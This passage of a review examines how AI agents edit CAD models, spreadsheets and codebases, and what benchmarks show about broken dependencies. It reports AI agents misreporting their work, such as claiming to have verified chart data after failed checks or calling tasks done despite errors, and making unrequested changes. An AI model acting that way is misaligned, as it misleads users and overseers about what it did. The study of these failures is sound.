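A user may request a change without naming a dimension. Sun and Sha distinguish parameter-level requests, which give explicit values, from operation-level requests, such as adding a rounded edge, and functional requests, such as making a part stronger. They trained Qwen3-32B on pairs of original and edited CAD programs and compared its edits with reference edits by *intersection over union*, the volume two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover together.

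| Type of request | Programs that could be built | Average overlap of those shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | 96.3% | 0.935 |
| Operation | 93.3% | 0.871 |
| Functional | 90.9% | 0.708 |

Part of the fall from 0.935 to 0.708 is due to the scoring. Sun and Sha point out that a part can be strengthened in many ways, and an edit loses marks if it uses a different one from the reference. They therefore had another AI model judge the functional edits from pictures, and it gave 82% of them full marks. But dimensions are hard to judge from pictures, so the true success rate remains unclear.

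High overlap doesn't prove that an edit is correct, either. If the plate is widened to 120 mm but its 8 mm hole stays at 50 mm instead of moving to 60, a bolt would miss the hole. The plate's overlap with the correct one is still 0.986, because the misplaced hole and the correct hole together take up only 1.4% of the volume.

### References that survive a rebuild

One remedy is to identify geometry by what produced it. In Sun and Sha's CAD language, an operation can refer to the top face of a particular earlier feature by name. If a user changes how far that feature revolves, the face moves but keeps its name, so a bevel on it moves too. In the plate, step 5 would refer to the edge that the rectangle's right side produced, so the software would find it at 120 mm.

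Sun and Sha compared their language with CadQuery, a Python library for CAD. After an edit, 82.5% of programs in their language could still be built, compared with 58.4% in CadQuery. But they had trained a model on their language and used one they hadn't trained for CadQuery, and the two tests used different parts, so the names in their language can't explain the whole difference.

*A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling* (Cheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence. Its system, DIP-CAD, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to build a FreeCAD model from a picture, one operation at a time. At each step, GPT-5.6 Sol receives the unfinished part, with identifiers on its edges, and a table of the geometry. It selects the faces and edges for the next operation by identifier, so the operation stays attached to them.

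DIP-CAD also ties new sketches to existing geometry. It projects the part's edges onto the sketch plane, looks for lines and points that coincide with the new drawing, and turns those matches into permanent constraints. FreeCAD's solver rejects any constraint that conflicts with the others. For example, if a circle was drawn around an existing hole, a constraint can make the two share a centre and radius, so the circle grows when the hole does.

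To test the models, Cheng and colleagues increased every extrusion depth by 10%. All 100 parts in their own test set still rebuilt with the constraints to existing geometry, compared with 89 without them. Comparing the shapes before the edit would have shown almost none of this benefit, because average overlap with the target was 0.473 with the constraints and 0.470 without.

An overlap of 0.47 is low, so DIP-CAD often produces a part that rebuilds reliably but has the wrong shape. The test also changes all the depths together and compares overall shapes, so it gives little evidence of whether each hole or rib kept its intended position. In the one part that Cheng and colleagues show in detail, the sketches tied to the central hole follow when it widens, and the later rounding and revolving operations still find their edges.

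### Keeping a repair local

Better references reduce the number of failed rebuilds, but an agent still has to repair those that occur. Without limits on the repair, it may rewrite the whole program and lose features that were correct. *TraceCAD* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) limits the repair with a dependency graph. The graph has an arrow from each modelling step that produces a value to every later step that uses it.

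When a part fails to build or looks wrong, TraceCAD picks the step most likely to be at fault and lets the agent edit that step and the ones that feed directly into it. If that isn't enough, it can open the steps one level further back. The agent tries at most three repairs for each set of editable steps, and TraceCAD runs the complete program for each repair. It checks the later steps after the repair but doesn't automatically open them to editing, because most steps build on the same base shape and almost everything would become editable. A full rewrite is still available when no local repair can express the change.

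TraceCAD searches backward from a fault to its possible causes, whereas Lin and colleagues search forward from a deliberate change to everything that might have to change as a result. An agent that widens a plate on request needs the forward search too, because the parts it has to update are downstream of the change.

Fan and colleagues tested the system on 200 parts built from text descriptions. They measured damage as the share of correct geometry that a repair destroyed plus the amount of wrong material it added, relative to the reference part. With the full system, the average was 0.35, which is still a lot of damage for a repair. Without the local search, it was 0.73, and the agent needed 3.0 attempts per part instead of 1.5. That version also lacked the procedure that runs several candidate repairs and keeps the best, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the graph.

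TraceCAD relies on a vision model to compare pictures of the part before and after each repair, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the model's judgement isn't geometric proof. The model would probably miss a gap of 0.289 mm between two centres, although a CAD program can measure that distance exactly. *ReliCAD* (2026) similarly criticises CAD agents in general for mostly using the software to carry out commands and making little use of its ability to solve constraints, update parameters and report measurements. An agent could use all three to test its own plate by setting the width to 120 mm, rebuilding, measuring the hole's position and then restoring the original width.

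## Spreadsheets: when every value recalculates and the model is still wrong

Unlike a CAD rebuild, a spreadsheet's recalculation rarely fails. But formulas process wrong inputs the same way as right ones, so one mistake can put wrong figures in every cell that depends on it without causing an error message.

### Wrong totals with no error message

Suppose a shop keeps its monthly costs in five cells.

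| Cell | Item | Contents | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Wages | 600 | 600 |
| B2 | Rent | 300 | 300 |
| B3 | Subtotal | =SUM(B1:B2) | 900 |
| B4 | Advertising | 100 | 100 |
| B5 | Total | =B3+B4 | 1,000 |

Wages then rise to 700, so the total should be 1,100. The next table shows what happens if the workbook already contains a mistake.

| Mistake | Total shown | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone typed 900 over the subtotal's formula | 1,000 | 1,100 |
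| Someone added a row for insurance, which costs 50, but the subtotal still covers only wages and rent | 1,100 | 1,150 |
| The total adds all four cells above it, so it counts wages and rent twice | 2,100 | 1,100 |

The spreadsheet shows no error because every formula is valid. The typed-over subtotal is especially hard to notice because the total was correct until wages changed. An agent that checked the figures right after typing 900 would have found nothing wrong.

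Experts who inspected workbooks for *MBABench* (2026), a benchmark of finance tasks, found that the Excel versions of Claude and ChatGPT tend to type in results instead of formulas. The numbers are usually right, but they won't update when an input changes.

### SpreadsheetBench 2

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 321 tasks drawn from business workbooks. On average, a workbook has 11.8 sheets and the agent has to change 593.5 cells. Finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours writing the tasks and reference solutions. Agents could run code and view sheets for up to 50 turns.

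The benchmark has two main measures. The first is the share of *target cells*, the cells that have to change, whose computed values match the reference. A typed number in place of a formula counts as a match here if the value is right. The second is the share of tasks in which every cell in the workbook matches, including those the agent should have left alone.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best results of the eight models.

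| Type of task | Tasks | Average sheets | Average cells to change | Target cells right | Tasks entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 97 | 1.2 | 65.7 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Completing a financial model | 100 | 15.3 | 1,164.5 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Debugging | 100 | 21.1 | 656.6 | 50.4% | 12.0% |
| Making a chart | 24 | 1.7 | 88.3 | not measured | 62.5% |
| All | 321 | 11.8 | 593.5 | 77.2% | 34.9% |

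An AI model grades the charts against a checklist, and a chart can pass without meeting every item. Without the charts, the tested model got 97 of 297 workbooks (32.7%) entirely right.

In the debugging tasks, experts planted errors of ten types in a finished workbook. The instructions don't tell the agent where the errors are.

| Error | What is wrong | Target cells right, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
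| Incorrect sign | A number is positive when it should be negative, or the reverse | 86.6% |
| Incorrect lookup | A lookup formula searches the wrong range or returns the wrong match | 57.6% |
| Relative or absolute reference | A reference shifts when someone copies the formula, but should stay fixed, or the reverse | 56.5% |
| Inconsistent colour | The font colours that mark inputs, formulas and links don't match the contents | 48.5% |
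| Unit mismatch | A formula mixes units, such as thousands and millions | 45.0% |
| Cross-sheet reference | A link to another sheet is missing, broken or wrong | 43.7% |
| Double counting | A calculation includes the same amount more than once | 40.3% |
| Embedded number | A formula contains a typed number instead of a reference to an input | 39.5% |
| Incorrect average | An average covers the wrong range | 27.3% |
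| Error value | A formula returns a message such as #REF! | 18.4% |

The lowest score is for errors the spreadsheet displays. A #REF! message shows that a formula has lost the cell it referred to, so the agent has to work out which cell that was. The error also spreads to every formula that uses the result. In one example, it fills almost an entire table of investment returns.

### Why the errors must cluster

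On the financial models, Claude got 89.7% of the target cells right and 34% of the workbooks perfect. If each cell were right with probability q, independently of the others, a workbook with n target cells would be perfect with probability

qⁿ = 0.897¹¹⁶⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁵

so there would be practically no perfect workbooks. Independent errors would produce 34% perfect workbooks of this size only if the model got about 99.9% of cells right, or one wrong in every 1,080. The workbooks vary in size, but that can't explain the result. At 89.7% per cell, a workbook would need to have only about ten target cells to have a one-in-three chance of being perfect.

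The errors must therefore cluster in some of the workbooks. 34 workbooks are perfect, and the other 66 average 84.4% of target cells right, which leaves about 180 wrong cells in a workbook of average size. A single wrong formula can cause many of these, because the cells that depend on it get wrong inputs. An agent that copies a bad formula across ten years of forecasts also gets ten cells wrong with one mistake.

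Zhu and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two measures that models can edit single cells fairly well but struggle to keep a whole workbook consistent. The gap alone is weak evidence for that, since any error rate looks worse when one wrong cell fails the whole task. However, 34% is surprisingly high given how many cells each task involves, which suggests that a typical failed workbook contains a few mistakes with wide effects.

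Suppose one bad formula has made 180 of 1,164 cells wrong. A reviewer who reads the formulas in 20 random cells has less than a 2% chance of finding the bad one, because the other 179 wrong cells have correct formulas with wrong inputs. If the reviewer instead compares the values of those 20 cells with figures known to be right, the chance of finding an error is about 97%. It is therefore better to check values first, especially totals and other final results, and then trace a wrong value back to its cause. Once someone repairs the bad formula, recalculation corrects the other 179 cells.

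### Too little inspection and the wrong cells

Zhu and colleagues had Claude Code sort Claude Opus 4.6's failures by main cause. The most common causes were *insufficient inspection*, where the agent edits before it has seen enough of the workbook, and *wrong target selection*, where it makes the right kind of change in the wrong place.

An agent had to fill six groups of empty cells in a bank's financial model. It wrote formulas from general knowledge, such as equity divided by the number of shares, without checking which rows held those figures. Only 3 of the 73 target cells were right. Filling the cells also broke some existing formulas that relied on the empty cells counting as zero. One cell that should have held 0.0236 showed #VALUE! instead.

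In a model of Procter & Gamble, the agent needed the debt-to-equity ratio. It copied the definition of debt from a neighbouring formula, which included short-term borrowing, while the reference included only long-term borrowing. One resulting ratio was 0.4591 instead of 0.2265. Analysts use both definitions, so this failure is less clear-cut than the bank's.

An agent can also find an error and leave it in place. In a 13-sheet model of the car-repair chain Monro, two lines for lease debt drew on the same cells, so the same debt appeared as both a current and a long-term liability. The agent found this and two other cases of double counting, but fixed only the other two. It got 89.7% of the target cells right, and one figure came out at 1,259.34 instead of 1,094.14. Zhu and colleagues classify this as insufficient inspection, although the agent had seen the problem, so the categories are only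 a rough guide.

The agent's instructions may have encouraged this caution. The agent was told to avoid altering cells that already contained values unless the task explicitly said to, and debugging mostly involves altering such cells. Even so, in another debugging task that only required correcting font colours, the agent changed a value from −0.3 to 0.3.

The harness affects the results too. With the model GLM-5 on 50 tasks, Zhu and colleagues' own harness got 15.5% of tasks entirely right, Claude Code 14.2%, and two other coding harnesses, Cline and Kilo Code, 8.7% each. The share of target cells right varied by only about four percentage points. The highest and lowest whole-task scores differ by only three or four tasks, so the ranking could easily change on a larger sample. On 30 tasks, four commercial spreadsheet assistants did no better than the models in Zhu and colleagues' harness.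 The best assistant, Claude for Excel, scored 15.4%.

How an agent edits the spreadsheet may matter more. *Back to the Future* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on adding formulas, charts and other objects to real workbooks. Under strict grading, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 18.7% when it used the Python library openpyxl and 33.7% when it used VBA, Excel's macro language. Its partial-credit score rose much less, from 48.6% to 54.0%. Some of the difference comes from charts and pivot tables, which openpyxl handles poorly.

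### Local edits and coupled workbooks

*EvoCowork* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *local transformations*, such as cleaning up a column of email addresses, from *workbook computation*, where the agent builds or repairs formulas that depend on one another. Its other two categories are reconciling records from different sources and carrying an analysis through to a decision. It has 60 spreadsheet tasks, 19 of them from SpreadsheetBench 2.

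Liu and colleagues report results by difficulty, not by these categories. The best combination of model and harness, GLM 5.3 in Claude Code, averaged 46.8 out of 100 on spreadsheets, with 81.1 on the easiest fifth of tasks and 16.9 on the hardest. They ranked the tasks by how well another model had done, so the drop doesn't show that coupled formulas make a task hard. GLM 5.3 scored 12.2 in another harness, OpenHands, largely because it delivered no file in two-thirds of the spreadsheet tasks.

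Across all 240 office tasks, wrong facts and calculations were the most common fault, while unrequested changes to protected content affected at most 5.8% of tasks. As with building models, agents more often get the requested work wrong than damage something unrelated. The best average score fell to 30.6 on tasks that combine several kinds of office file. A workbook total quoted in a report doesn't recalculate when the workbook changes, so the agent has to update it separately.

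Scores on the original SpreadsheetBench show the contrast between local and coupled work more clearly. *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) collects 912 questions from Excel forums, mostly about isolated edits. An agent from the Chinese office-software maker WPS scored 73.46% on them in June 2026, according to 新浪网's *WPS AI表格Agent登顶国际榜单,首次超越人类专家水平* (2026). In September, WPS's agent led SpreadsheetBench 2 with 50.86%, according to 张's *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？* (2026). The best agents exceed 90% on a checked set of 400 of the older questions. The newer tasks also require more financial knowledge, so dependencies explain only part of the difference.

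Newer general-purpose models have made little visible progress on SpreadsheetBench 2. The model card *Kimi K3* gives 34.8% for Kimi K3, 34.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, all close to the 34.9% of the older Claude Opus 4.6. But Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, ran these models in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so differences in harness may hide some improvement. WPS's higher score also suggests that current models can do better in a specialised agent.

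### Checks that suit a workbook

The agent has to recalculate the workbook before checking any values, because a library such as openpyxl writes a formula into the file without calculating its result. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark of how agents acquire reusable skills, records one agent that noticed the missing values and made sure every formula had a value. Another reported saving its workbook successfully but hadn't recalculated it. Sigurðarson (2026) argues in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* for building recalculation into the agent's tools. Sigurðarson's company, GRID, scored 91.25% on the 400 older questions with such an agent.

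A *balance identity* is an equation that must hold if the workbook is right. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the closing cash in the cash-flow statement must equal the cash on the balance sheet. In the shop's workbook, the total minus wages, rent and advertising must be zero. The result is −100 with the typed-over subtotal and 1,000 with the double count, so the check reveals both errors. With the missing insurance row, the result is still zero unless someone adds insurance to the check.

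Checking that a balance sheet balances can't detect a mistake that changes both sides equally. If an agent enters sales growth of 50% instead of 5%, profit, cash and equity can all be wrong while the sheet still balances. An agent can also get the check itself wrong. In the bank's model, the row containing this check was one of the six groups of cells the agent had to fill.

*Formula consistency* checks compare the formulas along a row. In a forecast, each year's cell usually contains the same formula shifted by one column. For example, =C5*C6 in cell C7 and =D5*D6 in cell D7 both multiply the two cells above. A program can flag any cell that breaks the pattern, such as a typed number in a row of formulas. Uniyal and colleagues group formulas this way to build their benchmark. The same grouping would let a reviewer read each distinct formula once instead of every copy. A consistency check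 wouldn't catch the Procter & Gamble ratio if the agent used the same wrong formula in every year.

A *before-and-after comparison* tests whether an edit preserved everything it should have. The agent saves a copy of the workbook, makes the edit, and lists every cell whose typed value or formula changed. Any change the request didn't call for is suspect, such as the −0.3 that became 0.3. Computed values need a separate list, because many of them should change. That list would have shown the new #VALUE! error in the bank's model, even though the agent hadn't touched the formula in that cell.

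None of these checks is certain to find a number typed in place of a formula if its value is still correct. The agent can test for one by changing an input, as with the CAD parameters earlier. If wages go up by 100 and the total doesn't, something between them no longer calculates. Graders need a similar test, because when Liu and colleagues replaced formulas with constants in seven tasks, the workbooks still earned 75 to 79% of the marks.

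### Do agents run these checks?

Little public evidence suggests that agents run such checks unless told to. Zhu and colleagues' instructions include a verification step, but the verification they measure is rereading the modified cells. Rereading can confirm that a formula is in place, but not that it is correct.

Agents can also misreport the results of their checks. In one chart task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried three times to confirm that its chart contained the right data. None of the attempts succeeded, but the agent said it had confirmed from the file that all four series were present. The chart met 3 of its 23 criteria.

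GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* describes plans for a stricter rule requiring its agent to check that cells are empty or safe to overwrite before filling them with formulas. In two of the three questions the agent consistently failed, it had missed information already in the sheet, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding about inspection.

The newest models make few mistakes on simpler office work, but they still tend not to report the ones they make. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports scores of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 52 browser-based tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Models lost most of the remaining points by misreading the screen, and usually reported the work as done anyway. A harness that blocks saving a workbook until its balance check equals zero wouldn't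 depend on the agent's report.

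## Code: multi-file changes and what they break

When an agent changes a function, it must also update every call that no longer fits, because a codebase has no equivalent of a spreadsheet's recalculation or a CAD program's rebuild. Compilers, type checkers and tests expose only some of those calls, so the agent has to find the others itself.

### A function with three callers

Suppose a shop's website has a function, `courier_fee(weight, distance)`, that calculates a fee of €2 per kilogram plus €0.10 per kilometre. Sending a 3 kg parcel 50 km costs €11. The shop starts delivering abroad, and an agent adds a required third argument for the country.

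Three pages use the function. The checkout and returns pages call it by name. The quote page shows the price of whichever delivery method the customer picks. Like the program that called `export_csv` earlier, this page builds the function's name as it runs, here by adding `_fee` to the delivery method's name.

| Caller | Text search for the name | Type checker | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
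| Checkout page | Finds the call | Reports a missing argument | One test fails |
| Returns page | Finds the call | Reports a missing argument | No test covers the page |
| Quote page | Finds nothing | Reports nothing | The only test picks postal delivery, so it passes |

The agent repairs the first two pages and every check passes, but the website fails for the first customer who picks a courier on the quote page. Even a strict compiler such as Java's might not have caught this, because a Java program can look up a function by name at runtime, and the compiler doesn't check those calls.

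If the agent instead reverses the two original arguments to match the shop's other functions, there is no crash or error message. Both arguments are plain numbers, so compilers and type checkers still accept every old call. Any page the agent doesn't update now charges €100.30 for the same parcel, because the function treats 50 km as 50 kg. Only a test that checks the price would catch this.

### Bugs that need several edits

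*Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested four coding agents on 404 real bugs, 372 in Java and 32 in Python. Developers had fixed each bug by editing at least two separate blocks of code, called *hunks*. The agents received the bug report, the commands for compiling and testing, and an instruction to avoid regressions.

| Agent and model | Changed every file the developers changed | Patch compiled | All tests passed | Average fall in failing tests |
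|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 100% | 92.8% | 2.17 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 75.2% | 98.8% | 87.4% | 2.16 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.3% | 93.8% | 43.1% | −2.10 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-coder-flash | 40.3% | 97.0% | 27.0% | −1.50 |

Compiling caught few of the failures. Qwen Code's patches compiled for 392 bugs but fixed only 109. Claude Code and Codex fixed more bugs than you would expect from the file column, because a bug can have more than one good fix. In one case, the developers changed three files to handle a missing value safely, while Claude Code needed to change only one.

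All four agents failed to fix twelve of the bugs, and Nashid and colleagues examined three of these closely. The largest was in JacksonDatabind, a Java library for converting data. The developers fixed it with 26 edits across 16 files, and many of the edits replaced one method of reading an error message with another. Claude Code changed 3 of the 16 files. Codex changed 2 of them and 2 others that didn't need changing. Gemini CLI made 51 edits to a single file, and Qwen Code made 86 tool calls without producing a valid patch. Nashid and colleagues recommend listing every use of the old method before editing, which would have given the agents a checklist.

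The code that depends on an edit can also be only a few lines away. A function in the astronomy library Astropy had to handle both ordinary text and raw bytes. Three of the agents converted bytes to text at the top of the function but didn't change the comparisons further down. The original test still failed, and other tests broke.

The third bug was in Closure, a compiler for JavaScript, and needed changes to three files. Claude Code and Codex each changed two. Claude Code fixed all 12 failing tests and Codex fixed 10, but both broke two tests that had passed before. Those two tests failed because the edited files now represented certain names in a new form, while the third file, which both agents had missed, still expected the old one.

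This bug also exposes a weakness in the study's regression measure, which is the last column of the table. For each patch that compiles, Nashid and colleagues calculate

regression reduction = failing tests before − failing tests after

Claude Code's patch for Closure fixed 12 tests and broke two working ones, so it scores 12 − 2 = 10, far above Claude Code's average of 2.17. A patch with a positive score fixed more tests than it broke, but it may still have broken some.

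The averages also depend heavily on a few patches, as they did in the experiment with TDAD's test map. Qwen Code's worst patch added 543 test failures, and without it the agent's average would be about −0.1 instead of −1.50. Gemini CLI's worst patch added 488, and without it that agent's average would be about −0.8. Both agents' median patches left the number of failing tests unchanged.

Counting the patches that left more tests failing than before is more informative. They were 1.7% of the patches from Claude Code, 2.5% from Codex, 10.4% from Qwen Code and 11.3% from Gemini CLI. Claude Code's 1.7% is only seven patches, but it failed on just 29 bugs, so about a quarter of its failed repairs increased the number of failing tests.

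Bugs were harder to fix when the edits spanned more files, though not dramatically so for the better agents. Claude Code fixed every bug confined to one method or class and 13 of the 15 whose edits were scattered across the codebase. Codex fixed 92% of the first group and 11 of the 15 in the second. Seven of the twelve bugs that no agent fixed needed changes in only one file, and eight of the twelve came from JacksonDatabind. That library relies on deep inheritance and on annotations, which are labels that change how code behaves, so hidden dependencies may matter more than how widely the edits are spread.

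In Gemini CLI's failed repairs, 11.6% of its three-step sequences were three edits in a row with no compiling or testing between them, compared with 4.5% in successful repairs. Its most common sequence in successful repairs was to edit, compile and test.

Better search helped two coding agents fix more bugs but didn't help them avoid breaking other code. Nashid and colleagues gave Gemini CLI and Qwen Code a tool, MAPLE, that looks up classes and functions by name across the codebase. With it, Gemini CLI repaired 47 of 82 sampled bugs, up from 39, and Qwen Code repaired 26, up from 24. But the average regression score got worse for both, falling from −0.96 to −1.78 for Gemini CLI. StateHarness had a similar result, with more bugs fixed and more regressions.

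All four models are old. Nashid and colleagues ran the Java tests in late 2025 and the Python tests in spring 2026. Current models would probably fix more of these bugs, although the developers' fixes are public and some models may have seen them in training.

### How often a new feature breaks an old test

A bug fix usually changes little, but a new feature can require changes to code that many other functions share. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) uses 199 tasks to measure the damage from such changes. The tasks extend Scorch, a library for calculations on large arrays of numbers, and all but five add a feature. Scorch's compiler translates each calculation into fast code, so one mistake in a shared part of the compiler can break many operations at once.

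Scorch also has unusually suitable tests. Most generate random arrays, run an operation on them in several storage formats, and compare the results with a trusted program's. To pass a task, an agent has to pass all the existing tests and any it wrote for the new feature.

| Agent and model | Tasks passed | Patches that broke an existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 16.1% |
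| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 23.6% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 42.7% | 27.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7% | 44.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 22.1% | 45.2% |

Opus 4.7 broke an existing test on 32 tasks and its predecessor on 54, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The Codex models, by contrast, suggest that a model can get better at building features without getting better at leaving the rest of the code intact. Their pass rate rose with each release, but the share of patches that broke something rose from 28.1% to 36.7% before falling to 23.6%. The first and last of these shares differ by only nine tasks, so that difference may be noise.

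In 19 of GPT-5.5's 82 failed runs, the agent's new tests all passed but an existing test broke. GPT-5.5 had more of these failures than any other model. The edits were locally correct, at least by the agent's own tests, so an agent that checked only those tests would have reported success each time.

The break rates probably overstate how often edits break something in ordinary use, because every task description told the agent not to run the test suite. The agents could compile the code but weren't supposed to look for regressions, though some did, including Opus 4.7 in 33 of its 129 successful runs. The rates are best read as how often a model's first version breaks something, before testing.

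Yan and Kjolstad conclude that the agents are better at adding something that fits Scorch's existing structure than at changing that structure. The two strongest agents both failed 31 tasks, which mostly involved the compiler's internal representation of a calculation, nested storage formats, or changes to every layer of the library. Yet Opus 4.7 passed 19 of the 20 storage-format tasks, which often require coordinated changes to several parts of the compiler. So agents can make changes that touch many parts, particularly when the codebase already has similar features to copy.

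Both Anthropic and OpenAI have released several newer models since these tests. The results also come from a single codebase, which has far better tests than most.

### What structural warnings are worth

When a codebase has few tests, a program can compare the code before and after an edit and warn about changes that look risky, such as a missing function. Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) applied such warnings to refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) in *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*.

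Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each restructured 150 files from 15 Java projects, once from a single prompt and once through a workflow with separate planning and checking steps. The prompts listed the functions that other files called and told the model to preserve them. A model could return only the file it was restructuring, so if it changed one of these functions, it could not update the callers in other files. In total, the models returned 1,455 complete files.

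The screening program marked 1,365 of the files, or 93.8%, as high risk, but found a broken caller for only 106, or 7.3%. It also compared features such as conditions and error handling, and flagged a possible change in behaviour in 19.9% of the files.

The high-risk label is easy to trigger. A file gets it if an edit renames a public function, changes its arguments, alters an annotation, or makes at least five changes to the file's imports and other dependencies. Of the 864 files for which Waseem and colleagues had detailed reasons, 76.6% reached the threshold of five dependency changes. Raising the threshold to 20 lowered the high-risk share only from 93.8% to 82.6%, because most files had also triggered another rule.

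The high-risk warning does little to guide a reviewer because it covers 1,365 of the 1,455 files. All 106 files with a detected broken caller were marked as high risk, but they made up only 7.8% of the marked files, compared with 7.3% of all files. Someone who reviewed only the marked files would skip just 90. The few available tests also suggest that the warning is a weak guide. Tests gave a clear result for 65 files, and 60 of them passed, including 50 marked as high risk. Even if all five files that failed were also marked, 50 of the 55 marked files with a clear result passed.

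The count of broken callers is more useful, but it isn't reliable either. The program finds calls by matching patterns in the text, so it could miss a caller like the shop's quote page, and it can also report a problem where none exists. Waseem and colleagues didn't compile any of the restructured files, although for most direct calls a Java compiler would have shown whether the call was broken.

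When an edit did break callers, the number broken varied widely. Of the 106 files, 28 broke a single caller, 17 broke more than 20, and the worst, a restructured file of integer arithmetic in Google's Guava library, broke 42. A file's length is a weak guide to this risk, since its correlation with the number of files that depend on it was only 0.22. A reviewer with limited time would do better to rank the warnings by how many callers each change could affect than to treat them all as high risk.

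The planning and checking steps made no clear difference. On the 705 pairs where both methods produced a complete file, the single prompt led to a broken caller 57 times and the workflow 49 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Changes nobody asked for

An agent can also change too much. The preservation check used for building models is hard to apply to code, because nobody specifies in advance which lines an agent may change, and a long patch may be justified.

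In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested whether each part of a patch was needed. They collected 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, all written with GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time, and reran the tests for the task. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

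For example, a function that reads dates raises an error on an empty string when it should return nothing. An agent's patch has four blocks: a check on the input's type, a line that writes to a log, the fix, and a renamed variable. Only removing the fix makes the test fail, so one block in four is needed and the patch scores 0.25.

Of the patches, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified, the set of Python issues also used to test TDAD. On these issues, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Program code made up only 21% of the extra edits, while tests made up 61%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting 5%. Outside test files, the models changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developers.

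The other 932 patches were for DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages. Those tasks mostly involve adding features, and 58% of the extra edits were code.

On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of a patch's code blocks were unneeded by this measure, on average. Because a task's tests don't cover everything a good fix should do, Goel and colleagues looked more closely at 3,559 of the unneeded blocks. An AI model wrote short programs that called the affected code with the block, without it, and then with the developers' own patch.

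| Effect of removing the block | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Behaviour changes, and the developers' patch behaves as if the block were there | 35.5% |
| Behaviour changes, and the developers' patch behaves as if the block weren't there | 44.6% |
| Behaviour changes, and the comparison with the developers' patch is mixed or matches neither | 8.5% |
| No change in behaviour | 11.5% |

The first three rows add up to the study's headline figure, that 89% of unneeded code changes behaviour. That figure can mislead because the first row is code that the developers evidently also wanted but no test covered. The second row is the real over-editing, with 1,586 blocks, or roughly one for every four patches. All the patches had passed their tests.

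Whether agents over-edit more than people depends on how unneeded code is defined. When Goel and colleagues used only the tests to decide, 11% of the agents' code and 14% of the developers' code was unneeded. When they also counted a block as needed if it matched the developers' behaviour, the figures were 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers. The second measure favours the developers because their own patch is the standard, so almost anything they added counts as needed.

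Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded blocks as part of the fix, and only 4% (154 blocks) while exploring or testing ideas. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of SWE-bench Verified (80.6% and 81.4%), but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

### Why extra tests may be welcome

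A test that the user didn't request can still catch bugs in the next edit. To find out how good the agents' tests were, Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the tests that already existed in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

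They were much weaker on code the task didn't need, where they caught 31.2% of the planted bugs. Added tests can also make an unrequested change harder to undo. In patches that contained both new tests and unneeded code, 38% of the blocks of test code referred to names found only in the unneeded code. A later agent that removed that code would break those tests and might conclude that it caused a regression.

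Few of the agents showed that their tests could detect the original problem. Of the patches with test changes, only 8.7% came from runs where a test failed before the fix and passed afterwards. In about half, the agent wrote all its tests after finishing the relevant code, which makes it easy to write a test that only confirms what the code already does.

Removing the excess automatically is risky. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each block of a finished patch and delete any they couldn't justify. The models found 35.5% of the unneeded code, and their deletions broke 1.8% of the patches. A program that deleted every block it could without failing the agent's tests or the project's existing ones found 67.3%, but more than half of what it deleted was needed, and about 11% of the patches no longer solved the task.

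### What maintainers reject

A project's maintainers decide whether to merge a patch, and they look for more than passing tests. Goel and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests.

METR's study tested older models than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which solved 89.4% and 84.4% of SWE-bench Verified in Goel and colleagues' runs. If maintainers still rejected half of the passing patches, fewer than half of the newer models' attempts would be fit to merge. The newer models may well write more acceptable patches, but higher test scores alone don't establish that.

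Unrequested changes are one plausible reason for rejection. Earlier research cited by Goel and colleagues found that reviewers prefer small, focused changes and take longer over large ones. It is unclear how much of the code that Goel and colleagues flagged a maintainer would object to. Of the blocks that failed their necessity test, 43% were outside the functions the developers had changed, and the rest were inside them. They have prepared a sample of 80 blocks for people to label as required or excessive, but so far only AI models have labelled them.

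## Checking the whole design before accepting an edit

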